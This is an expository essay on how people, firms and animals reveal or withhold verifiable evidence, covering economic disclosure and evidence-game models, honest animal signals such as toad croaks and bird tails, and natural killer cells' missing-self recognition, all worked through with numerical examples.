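Suppose a concert hall pays a pianist $100 for each style it expects him to know, and that pianists who know neither style, only classical, only blues, or both are equally common. If each has time to play two pieces, the argument of the disclosure game holds, and a pianist earns $0, $100 or $200 according to how many styles he knows. If each has time for only one, and those who know both styles choose by tossing a coin, then two thirds of the pianists who play a classical piece know only classical, and the same proportion holds for blues. The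 hall therefore pays $133 for either piece. Compared with playing two pieces, a pianist who knows both styles loses $67 and a specialist gains $33. Announcing that he knows both doesn't help the better pianist, because specialists can make the same announcement.

Bandwidth matters a good deal when agents with different aims can prove their claims, because it limits how much of their evidence can reach the receiver. Here, room for a second piece of evidence adds a message that only one type can send, whereas a wider channel for cheap talk only added more ways to say the same thing.

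When people can't show all their evidence, what they should show also depends on what the receiver will do with it. Suppose a clerk looks at only one document from each person. Xavier has only a lease, Zoe has only a payslip and Yusuf has both. If the office wants to admit Xavier and Yusuf but not Zoe, Yusuf has to show his lease. If it wants to admit Yusuf and Zoe but not Xavier, he has to show his payslip. Bull and Watson use an example of this form to show that without normality a piece of evidence has no fixed meaning. The office also cannot admit only Yusuf, because whichever document he shows, Xavier or Zoe could show one like it.

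When a seller can prove only part of what she knows, a shared convention about which part to prove can help buyers learn more. Lipman describes a model by the economists Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty in which a seller can demonstrate only one of a product's features. In an example with three features, each is as likely to be good as bad, and buyers pay the number of good features they expect. In one equilibrium, the seller demonstrates a good feature at random. Buyers learn only that there is at least one, and pay 1.71. In another, everyone expects her to demonstrate the first good feature on the list. If she demonstrates the first feature, buyers pay 2. If she demonstrates the second, they infer that the first is bad and pay 1.5, and for the third they pay 1. She follows the convention because the earliest good feature brings the best price. The average squared error of buyers' estimates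 is 0.75 with no demonstration, 0.43 when she picks at random and 0.31 under the convention.

The order in which people speak can also help. In a lawsuit that Lipman describes, one lawyer wants the judge to set high damages and her opponent wants low ones. Only the opponent has evidence, and all he can do with it is pick one figure and prove that the damages are not equal to it. If both sides present their cases at the same time, the judge cannot count on learning the true figure. Suppose instead that the first lawyer must name a figure before the opponent uses his evidence and names his own. The judge accepts the first lawyer's figure unless the opponent refutes it, in which case the judge accepts his. If the first lawyer exaggerates, the opponent can refute her figure and she loses, so she names the true figure, which he cannot refute. One proof is enough because he hears her figure before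 choosing which one to rule out. This scheme works because the parties move in turn, but Bull and Watson show that moving in turn adds nothing when the evidence structure is normal.

### Two qualities and one check

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out exactly how much a limit on proof can worsen a decision. In one example, a worker tells a firm about his performance in two earlier jobs, and the firm has time to call only one of his former bosses. Each performance has a score that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other. The firm wants to hire him if the scores add up to at least 1, but he wants the job whatever they are.

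If the firm makes no call, it is wrong half the time. Every applicant says whatever gives him the best chance, so the firm hires all of them with the same probability, q. It wrongly rejects a fraction 1 − q of the deserving half and wrongly hires a fraction q of the undeserving half, so its error rate is ½(1 − q) + ½q = ½ for any q.

The firm could always call the first boss and hire anyone with a score of at least ½. It would then wrongly reject applicants whose second score is high enough to make up for a low first score, and wrongly hire applicants whose second score is too low despite a high first score. If the two scores are plotted on a unit square, each group fills a triangle with two sides of length ½ and an area of 1/8, so the error rate is 1/4.

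It does better to let the applicant choose which boss it calls, and to hire him if the score is at least some threshold z, where z is ½ or more. It now wrongly rejects an applicant whose scores are both below z but add up to at least 1. These applicants fill a triangle with two sides of length 2z − 1. It wrongly hires an applicant who has one score of at least z but a total below 1, and these fill two triangles with sides of length 1 − z. The error rate is the total area,

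½(2z − 1)² + (1 − z)².

Raising z increases the first term and reduces the second. The slope of the whole expression is 6z − 4, which is zero at z = 2/3. Each of the three triangles then has an area of 1/18, so the total error rate is 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein report the same threshold and error rate.

The gain depends on the applicant's choice as well as on the threshold. If the firm always called the first boss and demanded 2/3, it would be wrong in 5/18 of cases, more often than with a threshold of ½. "Call my second boss" is cheap talk and would be worthless if no call followed, but it directs the firm's only check to where it is most useful.

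No other rule, however elaborate, does better. Each deserving applicant whose scores are both at most 2/3 can be grouped with two undeserving ones, who each match him on one score and are 1/3 lower on the other. Whatever the deserving applicant says, the firm either rejects him or hires him on the strength of at most one score. If it hires him, one of the other two has the same score, can say the same thing and will be hired too. The chances of a mistake for the three must therefore add up to at least 1. Deserving applicants of this kind fill an area of 1/18, so they and their counterparts contribute at least 1/18 to the overall chance of a mistake. Glazer and Rubinstein find two more groups of the same size that don't overlap with this one or each other, so the minimum is 3/18.

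The firm does not have to promise to follow the rule. Suppose that every applicant points to his better score. If that score is exactly 2/3, the other is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2/3, so there is an even chance that it reaches the 1/3 he needs. He probably deserves the job if his better score is above 2/3, and probably doesn't if it is below. The firm therefore wants to hire exactly the applicants it would hire under the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that whenever the number of types is finite, some best rule is credible in this way.

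For some questions the check has to be random. Suppose a suspect's lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other about the time of a crime, and the judge can investigate only one of them. If each witness may have named any of ten hours, and all hundred combinations are equally likely, learning what one witness said doesn't show whether the other agreed. If the judge released every suspect, he would be wrong in the 10 cases out of 100 in which the witnesses agree. He can do better by having the lawyer state both hours and then investigating one witness at random. A lawyer whose witnesses agree has to misstate at least one of the hours, so the judge catches him at least half the time. This reduces the mistakes to 5 on average, compared with at least 9 if the judge never randomizes.

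In some settings, a single random check can reveal everything. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) shows when this is possible. Suppose a firm will hire a candidate regardless and pay her the sum of her scores on two skills, each from 0 to 10. She states both scores, and the firm tests one skill, chosen with a probability proportional to the score she claims for it. If the test contradicts her, the firm assumes that her score on the other skill is 0. A candidate with scores of 8 and 0 earns 8 if she is honest. If she claims 8 and 2, the firm tests the first skill with probability 0.8 and pays her 10. With probability 0.2 it tests the second, finds a 0 and pays her nothing. She still earns 8 on average, and the same calculation shows that no other lie would earn her more than honesty.

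This works because a candidate caught lying loses what she would have earned honestly. An applicant whom the firm would rightly reject has nothing to lose, so he will take any chance of getting through. A candidate with scores of 8 and 0 also has nothing to lose if her pay is the *product* of her scores, since she would earn nothing by reporting them honestly. Carroll and Egorov's general condition follows this pattern. The receiver can learn everything if improving one quality is worth less to the sender when the other is already high, and cannot if it is worth strictly more.

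Even when a rule with few errors is an equilibrium, there may be other equilibria in which the receiver does worse. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) see no obvious reason why people should settle on the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. In their laboratory version of the hiring problem, receivers earned less than they would have under the best rule.

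### True items from a larger pile

Sometimes the sender shows only part of her evidence even though the receiver has time to examine all of it. Each item is genuine, but she deceives the receiver by choosing which ones to show. Milgrom's salesman also showed only some of his facts to a busy buyer, but the buyer could infer that the facts he had not seen were no better than the ones he had. This inference is harder if the receiver does not know how many items there are.

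Suppose a good drug helps three patients out of four and a mediocre one helps half. One firm has tested a good drug on 200 patients, with 150 recoveries and 50 failures. Another has tested a mediocre drug on 300 patients, with 150 recoveries and 150 failures. The second firm leaves out 100 of its failures, so the records it submits look identical to the first firm's. If the two kinds of firm are equally common, a regulator who sees 150 recoveries and 50 failures can only conclude that the drug has an even chance of being good. The first firm has hidden nothing, but although it can show the records it has, it cannot prove that it has no others.

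Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, finds that this kind of imitation is the best strategy when data sets are large. The sender drops observations until the rest look like a natural sample from a better state of the world. Senders with a lot of data do better than they would if receivers saw everything. Those who have little data, or whose true state is favorable, disclose all of it but still face the receiver's suspicion. Uncertainty about the amount of evidence also matters in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), where senders can run extra tests in private. Their freedom to hide results lowers their own payoff only if the receiver is unsure how much evidence they could gather.

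### Evidence games and leaning toward the truth

In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) ask whether a receiver who faces selective evidence should announce in advance how she will reward it. In an evidence game, the sender has a collection of true evidence and can show all of it or imitate any type whose collection is part of hers, so the evidence structure is normal. The sender wants the highest possible reward, while the receiver wants the reward to match the sender's worth, which does not necessarily increase with the amount of evidence she has.

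In one example, a professor negotiates his salary with a dean, who wants to pay him what he is worth. With probability ½ the professor has no evidence about his worth and is worth 60 on average. With probability ¼ he has good news, such as an accepted paper, and is worth 90. With probability ¼ he has bad news, such as a rejection, and is worth 30. A professor with good news shows it and gets 90. One with bad news hides it, so the dean can't tell him from a professor with no news and pays both their average worth, 50.

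She could not do better by promising in advance to reward candor. To make a professor reveal a rejection, she would have to pay him at least as much for showing it as for showing nothing. But a professor with a rejection is worth 30 and one with no news is worth 60, so paying extra for the rejection would move their salaries further from what they are worth. The best she can do is pay both 50, which is what happens without a promise.

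A small change to the example adds equilibria in which this result fails. Some professors now have both an acceptance and a rejection. A professor with only an acceptance has probability 0.20 and is worth 102, and one with both has probability 0.05 and is worth 42. In the sensible equilibrium, both types show the acceptance and hide any rejection, and the dean pays them their average, which is again 90. In another equilibrium, nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. She would assume that any professor who showed an acceptance was hiding a rejection and pay him 42, and because nobody shows one, nothing contradicts this belief.

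Hart and colleagues rule this out with a two-part condition called *truth-leaning*. First, a sender who would get the same reward for the whole truth as for part of it tells the whole truth. Second, there is always a tiny chance that a sender reveals everything, by a slip of the tongue or because he is candid. Because of the second part, a dean who sees an unexpected acceptance takes it at face value, as coming from someone with an acceptance and nothing else. She then pays 102, so the professor with only an acceptance shows it and no longer stays silent.

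Under this condition, Hart and colleagues prove that an evidence game has exactly one equilibrium outcome, and that it is also the best outcome the receiver could obtain by committing to a rule in advance. As with the dean, this is because a type hides evidence only to pass for a type worth more. To separate the two, the receiver would have to give the type worth less a larger reward, which she never wants to do.

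They also show that the result fails if any of its substantive assumptions is dropped. For example, a promise can help the receiver if different types of sender want different things. In the hiring problem with one phone call, where the evidence structure is not normal, the best rule is one equilibrium among several, so a firm might still gain by announcing it. For evidence games themselves, the choice of equilibrium looks sound because a different test supports it. Gieczewski and Titova rule out equilibria that a group of sender types could profitably break up by announcing a joint deviation, and they find that every truth-leaning outcome survives.

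Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to remain silent. American judges and juries may not hold a defendant's silence against him, which is a commitment to ignore it. According to the theorem, no such commitment can make verdicts more accurate, so Hart and colleagues argue that courts should be free to count silence against defendants. This conclusion is fair as far as accuracy goes, but the right also protects people from police pressure to talk, which the model leaves out.

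### What to ask besides whether it is true

Suppose the firm calls one of the applicant's two former bosses, who truthfully reports a score of 0.7. The applicant deserves the job if his other score is at least 0.3. If the firm picked the boss at random, the other score could be anything from 0 to 1, and the chance that he deserves the job is 70 percent. If the applicant picked the boss who thinks better of him, the other score is between 0 and 0.7, and the chance falls to 57 percent. If the firm had time for two calls and he gave it only one phone number, a skeptical firm would assume that the other score is below 0.3 and turn him down.

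So the receiver needs to know who chose the evidence and how much more the sender had room to show. She should also ask whether a worse type could have shown her the same thing, because a genuine item that every type has is no better than talk. When the sender picks from a pile of unknown size, learning the size may help her more than checking the items again. A regulator who knows that the second drug firm enrolled 300 patients can see that 100 records are missing. If she counts them all as failures, she gets the correct recovery rate of one half.

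## Signals that cannot be faked in animals and cells

In most of the examples so far, someone vouched for the evidence, such as the grading company that sealed the baseball card or the former boss who told the firm the truth about an applicant. Animals have no auditors or courts, but they also have to judge others that would gain by misleading them. A male toad deciding whether to challenge a rival benefits from knowing the rival's size, which a small rival would gain by exaggerating.

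A large toad makes a deeper croak than a small one because of the physics of sound production (Hurd 2010, *Honest Signaling*). Biologists call such a signal an *index*, a trait physically tied to the quality it shows, so that an animal without the quality cannot produce it. According to Penn and Számadó (2019, *The Handicap Principle*), John Maynard Smith first called these signals "revealing handicaps" and later renamed them.

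The new name, *index*, distinguished signals that cannot be faked from the *handicap*, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. A handicap is a trait, such as a peacock's train, that supposedly convinces others because it is wasteful. A weak peacock could grow a long train but would not survive the burden. An index is the biological equivalent of hard evidence, while a handicap is a kind of costly signal.

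### Why small toads croak

An index benefits a large toad, but it is less obvious why a small one would use it. The economist Robert Frank addressed this question in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) with what he called the full-disclosure principle. If some individuals gain by revealing a favorable trait, others have to reveal less favorable ones, because silence would suggest something worse. Once large toads gain by croaking, smaller ones have to croak too, and disclosure unravels down to the smallest toad, as it did with the five grades of quality.

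The toads don't have to reason about any of this. If males that challenge silent rivals win more fights than males that challenge at random, natural selection can spread the habit. It will then favor croaking in every male that sounds bigger than the average silent one.

The argument requires that the rival already knows the silent toad is there, because a toad that nobody has noticed reveals nothing by keeping quiet. A silent male may also never attract a female, so he has a good reason to croak even if nobody draws conclusions from silence. A pond full of small croaking toads therefore fits Frank's principle but is not strong evidence for it.

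### Toads that sound larger than they are

The croak is also an imperfect index of size. *Secrets of mating behavior may spring from toad studies* (Purdue News, 1995) describes research by Rick Howard, a Purdue University biologist who recorded American toads. Larger males croak more deeply, and females prefer deeper croaks. But males of every size call at a higher pitch when alone and lower their pitch when other males are calling nearby.

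A croak is therefore one-sided evidence. A deep croak shows that a toad is at least a certain size, but a high one shows little, because a large toad can make it too. Some exaggeration need not mislead listeners. Suppose every male can sound up to one centimeter longer than he is, and all of them exaggerate by the full centimeter. Listeners are then right to treat a male that sounds seven centimeters long as a six-centimeter toad.

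Croaks become less reliable when some males can exaggerate their size more than others. A croak that suggests a seven-centimeter toad could then come from a six-centimeter toad that exaggerates or a seven-centimeter one that doesn't, and the listener can only respond to the average size of the toads that make that sound. Hurd compares this to a city where 5 percent of the $20 bills are counterfeit. People there would still accept the bills but treat each as worth $19.

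Most green frog croaks are honest, but The New York Times (2006) reported that some small males lower their voices and scare off rivals that would beat them in a fight.

Even a perfect index of male size might not help a female American toad choose a better mate. Howard's team crossed each of 19 females with three males of different sizes and raised 500 hatchlings from each cross. The offspring of large fathers did not survive better, grow heavier or mature sooner than those of small fathers. Males contribute only sperm, so it is unclear what a female gains by choosing a large one.

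### What keeps the link in place

A toad's pitch depends on the physics of sound, but other indices, such as beetle horns and deer antlers, depend on how an animal grows. Emlen and colleagues propose in *A Mechanism of Extreme Growth and Reliable Signaling in Sexually Selected Ornaments* that these structures respond unusually strongly to insulin and related growth signals, which link an animal's growth to its condition. A beetle in poor condition would then grow small horns even if large ones would help it.

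The mechanism that ties a beetle's horn growth to its condition evolved, so it doesn't by itself show that the signal cannot be faked. A mutation could make horns less sensitive to condition, and a starved beetle that carried it would grow large ones. Something must have stopped such mutations from spreading.

*The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* (Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, 2014) adds a mechanism of signal growth to the standard model of costly signaling, so that the link between quality and signal can itself evolve. In this model, natural selection can favor an index because dishonesty is costly. If a mutation gives a starved beetle large horns, and the beetle loses more by growing and carrying them than it gains, selection removes the mutation and keeps horn size tied to condition. The growth mechanism makes the beetle's signal honest, and evolution has kept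 that mechanism because of the cost of dishonesty.

The same three biologists later worked out how much honest animals have to pay. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, start with a trait that already varies with quality before anyone uses it as a signal. Suppose the best tail length for flying is longer for better male birds. Females can then judge males by their tails, and a male gains by growing a tail somewhat longer than is best for flight. With suitable units, his fitness is

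exp(p − ½(a − n)²),

where p is the quality that females attribute to him, a is the length of his tail, and n is the length that would suit him best if females paid no attention to it. For each unit of quality, n increases by an amount β, the slope of the link between quality and tail length.

In the honest equilibrium, the tails of high-quality males also lengthen by about β per unit of quality. A small extra length x therefore makes such a male seem better by x/β, and it costs him about (a − n)x in the exponent. The two balance when a − n = 1/β, so his tail is longer than the best length for flight by 1/β. The formula then gives the cost of this exaggeration to an honest male, and the loss to a male who grows the tail of a male one unit better:

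| Slope β | Excess length of the tail | Fitness an honest male gives up | Fitness a faker loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2% | over 99.9% |

When the slope is shallow, a male can grow a better male's tail with little extra harm to himself. Good males then have to exaggerate until imitation does a faker more harm than good, which leaves them with a burdensome ornament. When the slope is steep, a faker would ruin himself, so honest males need hardly any exaggeration. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that the peacock's train may have started with a shallow slope and the barn swallow's more modest tail with a steep one. They are guessing about the past, but they think biologists could test the general prediction by comparing living species.

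### Costs or trade-offs

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, do not think that signals are honest because they handicap the signaller, and they argue that biologists have found no good evidence for this explanation. The peacock's train, the standard example of a handicap, does not seem to be much of one. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) cites a finding that males with longer trains take off faster than males with shorter ones.

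Their alternative, signaling trade-off theory, explains honesty by the different trade-offs that strong and weak animals face when having more of one thing means having less of another. Suppose a weak male with a modest display has a 60 percent chance of surviving the season and would father 2 young if he survived, for an average of 1.2. A larger display would raise the number of young to 2.5 but lower his chance of survival to 45 percent, so his average would fall to about 1.1. The same change lowers a strong male's chance of survival only from 80 to 72 percent, so his average rises from 1.6 to 1.8. Each male does best with the display that suits his strength, and the weak male would also father fewer young on average if his display were too small.

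Animals can also differ in how much they gain from a signal. A hungry chick gains more from a worm than a well-fed one does, so begging might be worthwhile only for the hungry chick, even if it tires both equally. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) constructed examples in which animals signal honestly at no loss to themselves, even though the signaller's and receiver's interests conflict.

Számadó and colleagues argue that an index also needs a trade-off, and they criticize the 2014 index model by Biernaskie and colleagues for still using the language of costs. But in the passage they quote, Biernaskie and colleagues write that the *potential* cost of faking is what matters, and that honest animals may incur very little cost. Both sides therefore think that a signal is honest when faking it would do the faker more harm than good.

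The critics' complaint about deception is stronger. They expect deception wherever the trade-off that kept a signal honest disappears, but they say costly signaling theory has explained little about dishonest signals. The 2023 paper adds that a model with an honest equilibrium doesn't show that evolution will reach it, or that no partly dishonest equilibrium exists. Grossman and Milgrom proved that sellers with verifiable evidence reveal everything in every equilibrium, whereas these models of animal signals show only that an honest equilibrium is possible.

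If animals signal honestly because they would lose too much by faking, hard evidence and costly signals may not be separate kinds of thing. In the table, as the slope gets steeper, the honest male's loss approaches zero and the faker's approaches everything he has. At that limit, the signal would work exactly like the free, unforgeable evidence in a disclosure game. Hurd similarly raises the possibility that toads have already deepened their croaks as far as is worthwhile, so that what looks like a physical limit is partly due to the drawbacks of croaking any deeper.

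Whether a signal counts as hard evidence can therefore depend on how much time a cheat has. A small toad cannot rebuild his vocal cords overnight, however much he would gain from a deeper croak, but over many generations his descendants might evolve heavier ones if the reward were large enough. In the 2018 model, stronger female preferences also lead to more exaggeration, so the size of the reward matters even for a trait that no individual can change at will. Similarly, an ordinary seller cannot forge the sealed case around a graded baseball card at short notice, but if prices rose enough, it would be worth someone's while to learn how. It is reasonable to treat such evidence as unforgeable as long as forging it would not be worthwhile.

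### Cells that fail to identify themselves

The immune system attacks some cells because they lack a signal. Most healthy cells display *MHC class I molecules* on their surface. These molecules carry fragments of the proteins inside the cell, and killer T cells, a type of white blood cell, destroy cells that display fragments of a virus. Many viruses therefore interfere with the display (Stokic-Trtica, Diefenbach and Klose, 2020, *NK Cell Development in Times of Innate Lymphoid Cell Diversity*). An infected cell without MHC class I molecules escapes the T cells but becomes a target for *natural killer cells*, which attack cells that display too little MHC class I.

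Biologists call this *missing-self recognition*. Klas Kärre proposed it in 1981 in his doctoral thesis at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, where researchers had discovered natural killer cells a few years earlier. *Fifty Years of Natural Killer Cells* (Lundqvist, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how he arrived at it by asking which cells natural killer cells spare instead of which ones they kill. Natural killer cells easily killed tumor cells that displayed little MHC class I. Interferon, which increases that display, made the tumor cells resistant.

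Those observations did not show that the display itself protected the cells, since interferon might have changed something else. To test this more directly, the immunologist Wayne Yokoyama and his colleagues added a gene for one MHC class I molecule to mouse tumor cells that natural killer cells readily destroyed. The altered cells resisted natural killer cells that had a receptor called Ly-49A, but natural killer cells without the receptor still killed them. Blocking either the receptor or the MHC molecule with antibodies removed the protection. The display therefore protects a cell by switching off the natural killer cell that touches it.

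Natural killer cells can attack cells that are neither infected nor cancerous. Stokic-Trtica and colleagues cite experiments in which these killer cells rejected healthy bone marrow from mice that could not display MHC class I.

The likeness to unraveling is only an analogy. A natural killer cell responds to a missing display because it evolved to, without inferring anything. The display also does not spread from the healthiest cells to the less healthy ones, the way disclosure spreads down the grades of quality. Most cells in a body share genetic interests, so a healthy liver cell has nothing to gain by misleading a natural killer cell. The conflict comes from viruses and from cancer cells, which harm the body as they multiply. A virus does face a problem like that of a seller with a bad product, because the two defenses together expose the infected cell to attack whether or not it makes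 the display.

Some viruses get around this by imitating the display. Mouse cytomegalovirus makes a protein, m157, that resembles an MHC molecule. In most inbred strains of laboratory mice, m157 binds to an inhibitory receptor on natural killer cells, which protects the infected cell. In one common strain, however, natural killer cells have a receptor that activates them when it binds to m157, so the imitation reveals the infected cell.

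Red blood cells are an exception to the rule, because natural killer cells spare them even though they lack MHC class I. *Exploiting NK Cell Surveillance Pathways for Cancer Therapy* (Barrow and Colonna, 2019) explains that a missing display is not enough to cause an attack. The natural killer cell must also receive activating signals, often from molecules that appear on stressed cells, and it attacks only if these outweigh the inhibitory signals. The missing display removes inhibition, but a red blood cell presumably provides too little activation to trigger an attack.

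The response also depends on what is normal in the body where a natural killer cell develops. In mice and patients whose cells lack MHC class I, natural killer cells respond only weakly to stimulation and do not attack the body's own tissues. Healthy cells in these bodies also lack MHC class I, so its absence does not distinguish them from sick ones.

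## Senders who may have no evidence, or must pay to show it

The unraveling argument assumes that buyers know the seller has evidence and that she can show it for free. Without the first assumption, buyers cannot tell a seller with no evidence from one who is hiding bad evidence. Economists relaxed both assumptions within a few years of Grossman's and Milgrom's papers, and found that unraveling is then usually incomplete, with the sellers who have the worst evidence staying silent.

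### Silence with an innocent explanation

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why company managers withhold facts whose disclosure wouldn't harm the business. Managers are thought to have forecasts of annual earnings whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. If unraveling worked, managers would publish these forecasts. One reason they may not is that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied the same case.

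Suppose a seller's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With probability q she has proof of it, which she can show for free. Otherwise she doesn't know her quality, and she can't prove she has nothing to show. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and t is the price they pay a silent seller. A seller with proof shows it if her quality is above t and stays silent if it is below.

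Two groups of sellers are silent. Those without proof are a fraction 1 − q of all sellers and are worth ½ on average, so buyers underpay them by ½ − t. Those hiding their proof are a fraction qt of all sellers and are worth t/2 on average, so buyers overpay them by t/2. Buyers are right about silent sellers on average, so the two errors must cancel:

(1 − q)(½ − t) = qt × t/2.

The solution is

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

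| Chance that a seller has proof | Threshold and price of silence | Sellers in 1,000 without proof | Sellers in 1,000 hiding proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 500 | 207 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 100 | 216 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 | 90 |

Unraveling stops because the sellers without proof always stay in the silent group, and their average of ½ keeps the group's price up. Even a few of them can allow many others to stay silent. When only 1 percent of sellers have no proof, 10 percent are silent, and nine out of ten of those are withholding proof. In this example the silent share is always the square root of the share without proof, so it shrinks slowly as that share falls. The threshold would fall to 0.01 only if buyers were sure that all but about one seller in 10,000 had proof.

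Sellers without proof lose from this. In the last row of the table, such a seller's product is worth 0.5 on average, but she receives 0.09. She would gain more than anyone from proving that she has no evidence to hide, but she can't prove it.

Jung and Kwon noticed that later events can expose a seller who was hiding evidence. Suppose q is 0.9 and a seller of quality 0.2 stays silent because buyers pay silent sellers 0.24. Buyers then learn from another source that her quality is below 0.5. This halves the range of possible qualities, so the price they will pay if she stays silent also halves, to 0.12. She now does better to show her quality of 0.2, which reveals that she had been withholding the evidence.

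### Paying for proof

Now suppose buyers know that every seller has proof, but showing it costs her an amount c. If all sellers with quality below t stay silent, buyers pay a silent seller t/2. A seller of quality t gets t − c by disclosing, so she is indifferent when t − c = t/2, or t = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, the lowest fifth of sellers therefore stay silent, and at a cost of 0.5 or more, they all do. This is a version of the models in Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and a 1983 paper by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, with quality distributed uniformly.

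Buyers lose less information here than under Dye's kind of doubt. When disclosure costs 0.1, they know a silent seller's quality is between 0 and 0.2, whereas in the earlier example a silent seller could have any quality.

Economists have studied the *proprietary cost* of disclosure more than the cost of an audit. The proprietary cost is the harm a firm suffers when its rivals learn what it tells investors. A firm that proves its new product earns a wide margin also shows its competitors what to copy. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, point out that outsiders can rarely know how large this harm is, because it depends on factors like how easily rivals could imitate the product. Disclosure can even help the firm, if a rival sees the news and decides to stay out of the market.

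The effect of a cost also depends on how far the evidence can move the price. Suppose the seller has only a rough test, whose results put her expected quality anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. With a cost of 0.1, sellers in the lowest 0.2 of the range still hide, but they are now 40 percent of all sellers. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites Verrecchia's related general result that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure when the cost is fixed. But in Dye's case, stretching or shrinking the range of qualities doesn't change the share of sellers who hide, which depends only on how likely they are to have proof.

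Jovanovic doubted that more disclosure would be an improvement. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, four fifths of sellers pay it, an average of 0.08 across all sellers, yet the average price stays at 0.5. He concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, even when the information is useful to others, and that governments should subsidize sales *without* disclosure. He warned that the result seemed to depend on special features of his model, in particular that sellers cannot misrepresent their quality.

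### Why a cost need not stop the chain

In the example with five grades of quality, type 2 gains 0.5 by distinguishing herself from type 1. A fee of 0.4 doesn't deter her, so types 2 to 5 all pay it and buyers still learn every grade. The uniform example has no gap between the worst type and the next, so sellers just above the bottom gain almost nothing by disclosing, and even a tiny fixed fee keeps some of them silent.

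Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure is an equilibrium exactly when the cost of disclosing never exceeds the difference between the value proved and the worst possible value. With five grades, proving that she is not a 1 is worth 1 to a type 2 seller, so full disclosure remains an equilibrium for any fee up to 1. If the fee is 0.6 and buyers assume every silent seller is a 1, a type 2 seller pays the fee and keeps 1.4.

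But at a fee of 0.6 there is also an equilibrium in which types 1 and 2 both stay silent and receive 1.5 each, which both prefer to full disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that sellers could bring it about by proposing that buyers read silence as "1 or 2". Types 1 and 2, and no others, would want buyers to accept this proposal, so buyers who accepted it would be right. Full disclosure passes this test only when no equilibrium with partial disclosure exists. That is a much stricter requirement, and in the five-grade example it means a fee below 0.5.

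Some disclosure costs meet even the stricter requirement. Suppose quality is again uniform from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs a seller 40 percent of her quality. If every seller with quality up to t stayed silent, each would get 0.5t, but the best of them could keep 0.6t by disclosing. She would therefore disclose whatever t was, so unraveling would continue until every seller disclosed. If the cost were 60 percent, she could keep only 0.4t, and no seller would gain by disclosing. Bertomeu and colleagues show that the same arithmetic describes the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, with keeping the car in place of disclosing. The owner compares what the car is worth to her with the price of a car of unknown quality.

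Full disclosure can also survive a fixed cost when very bad news is common enough. In another of their examples, quality has no lower limit, and for any threshold below the middle of the distribution, the average seller under the threshold is worse than it by exactly 1. The best silent seller therefore always loses at least 1 by being valued at the average of all silent sellers, so she will pay any fee below 1 to disclose, however low the threshold falls. In the uniform example, the gap between her quality and that average shrinks as the threshold falls, until disclosing is no longer worth the fee.

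### When only the sender knows the cost

The same paper treats Dye's doubt and Verrecchia's fee as versions of one problem, in which each seller has her own cost of disclosure and buyers don't know it. If every seller has the same cost, the result is Verrecchia's model. If the cost is zero for some sellers and infinite for the rest, it is Dye's, because a seller with an infinite cost stays silent just as a seller without proof does. In every version, a seller discloses if her quality minus her cost is at least the price she would get by staying silent, which equals the average quality of the sellers who stay silent.

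Suppose half the sellers can disclose for free and the other half would have to pay 0.2. Buyers then pay a silent seller 0.14. Sellers with no cost disclose if their quality is above 0.14, and the others disclose only above 0.34, so 24 percent of sellers are silent. If every seller had faced the average cost of 0.1, only 20 percent would have been silent. The example also explains why some firms publish poor results while better ones say nothing. A seller of quality 0.2 who can disclose for free will do so, while a seller of quality 0.3 who would have to pay will not.

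Bertomeu and colleagues tested the idea on 19,060 firm-years of American earnings data, checking whether managers had issued a forecast for the following year. If all managers faced the same cost, none would publish a forecast below a certain level, but managers publish plenty of forecasts of bad news. Good news makes them only modestly more likely to issue one. By the paper's estimates, managers issue a forecast in 30 percent of cases when earnings turn out one standard deviation below analysts' expectations, and in 38 percent when they turn out one standard deviation above.

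The estimated cost of disclosing averages 1.8 standard deviations of earnings and varies so much between cases that it is negative about a third of the time. A manager with a negative cost benefits from the act of publishing, so she will release some news that is worse than what investors infer from silence. Negative costs may reflect real motives, such as fear of being sued by shareholders for withholding news, but "cost" here covers everything apart from the news itself that makes managers speak or keep quiet. The estimates are consistent with the claim that managers' reasons differ and that outsiders can't see them, but they don't show what those reasons are.

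### Choosing whether to find out

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a seller has evidence. In many cases, though, a seller chooses whether to look for it, and buyers don't see her choice. One might expect her to avoid learning anything bad so that she can truthfully say she has nothing to show.

Having no evidence stops being a good excuse for silence when evidence is cheap to get. Suppose no seller starts with evidence, but each can privately take a test that costs 0.1 and always reveals her quality. If buyers thought nobody took it, they would pay 0.5 for silence. A seller could then take the test, show any result above 0.5 and hide the rest. This would bring her 0.625 on average, a gain larger than the fee. Buyers realize this and pay less for silence, which makes the test even more attractive. In the end every seller takes it, the results unravel, and sellers keep 0.4 on average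 after the fee. They would do better on average if they could prove they had not taken the test, because buyers would then pay them 0.5.

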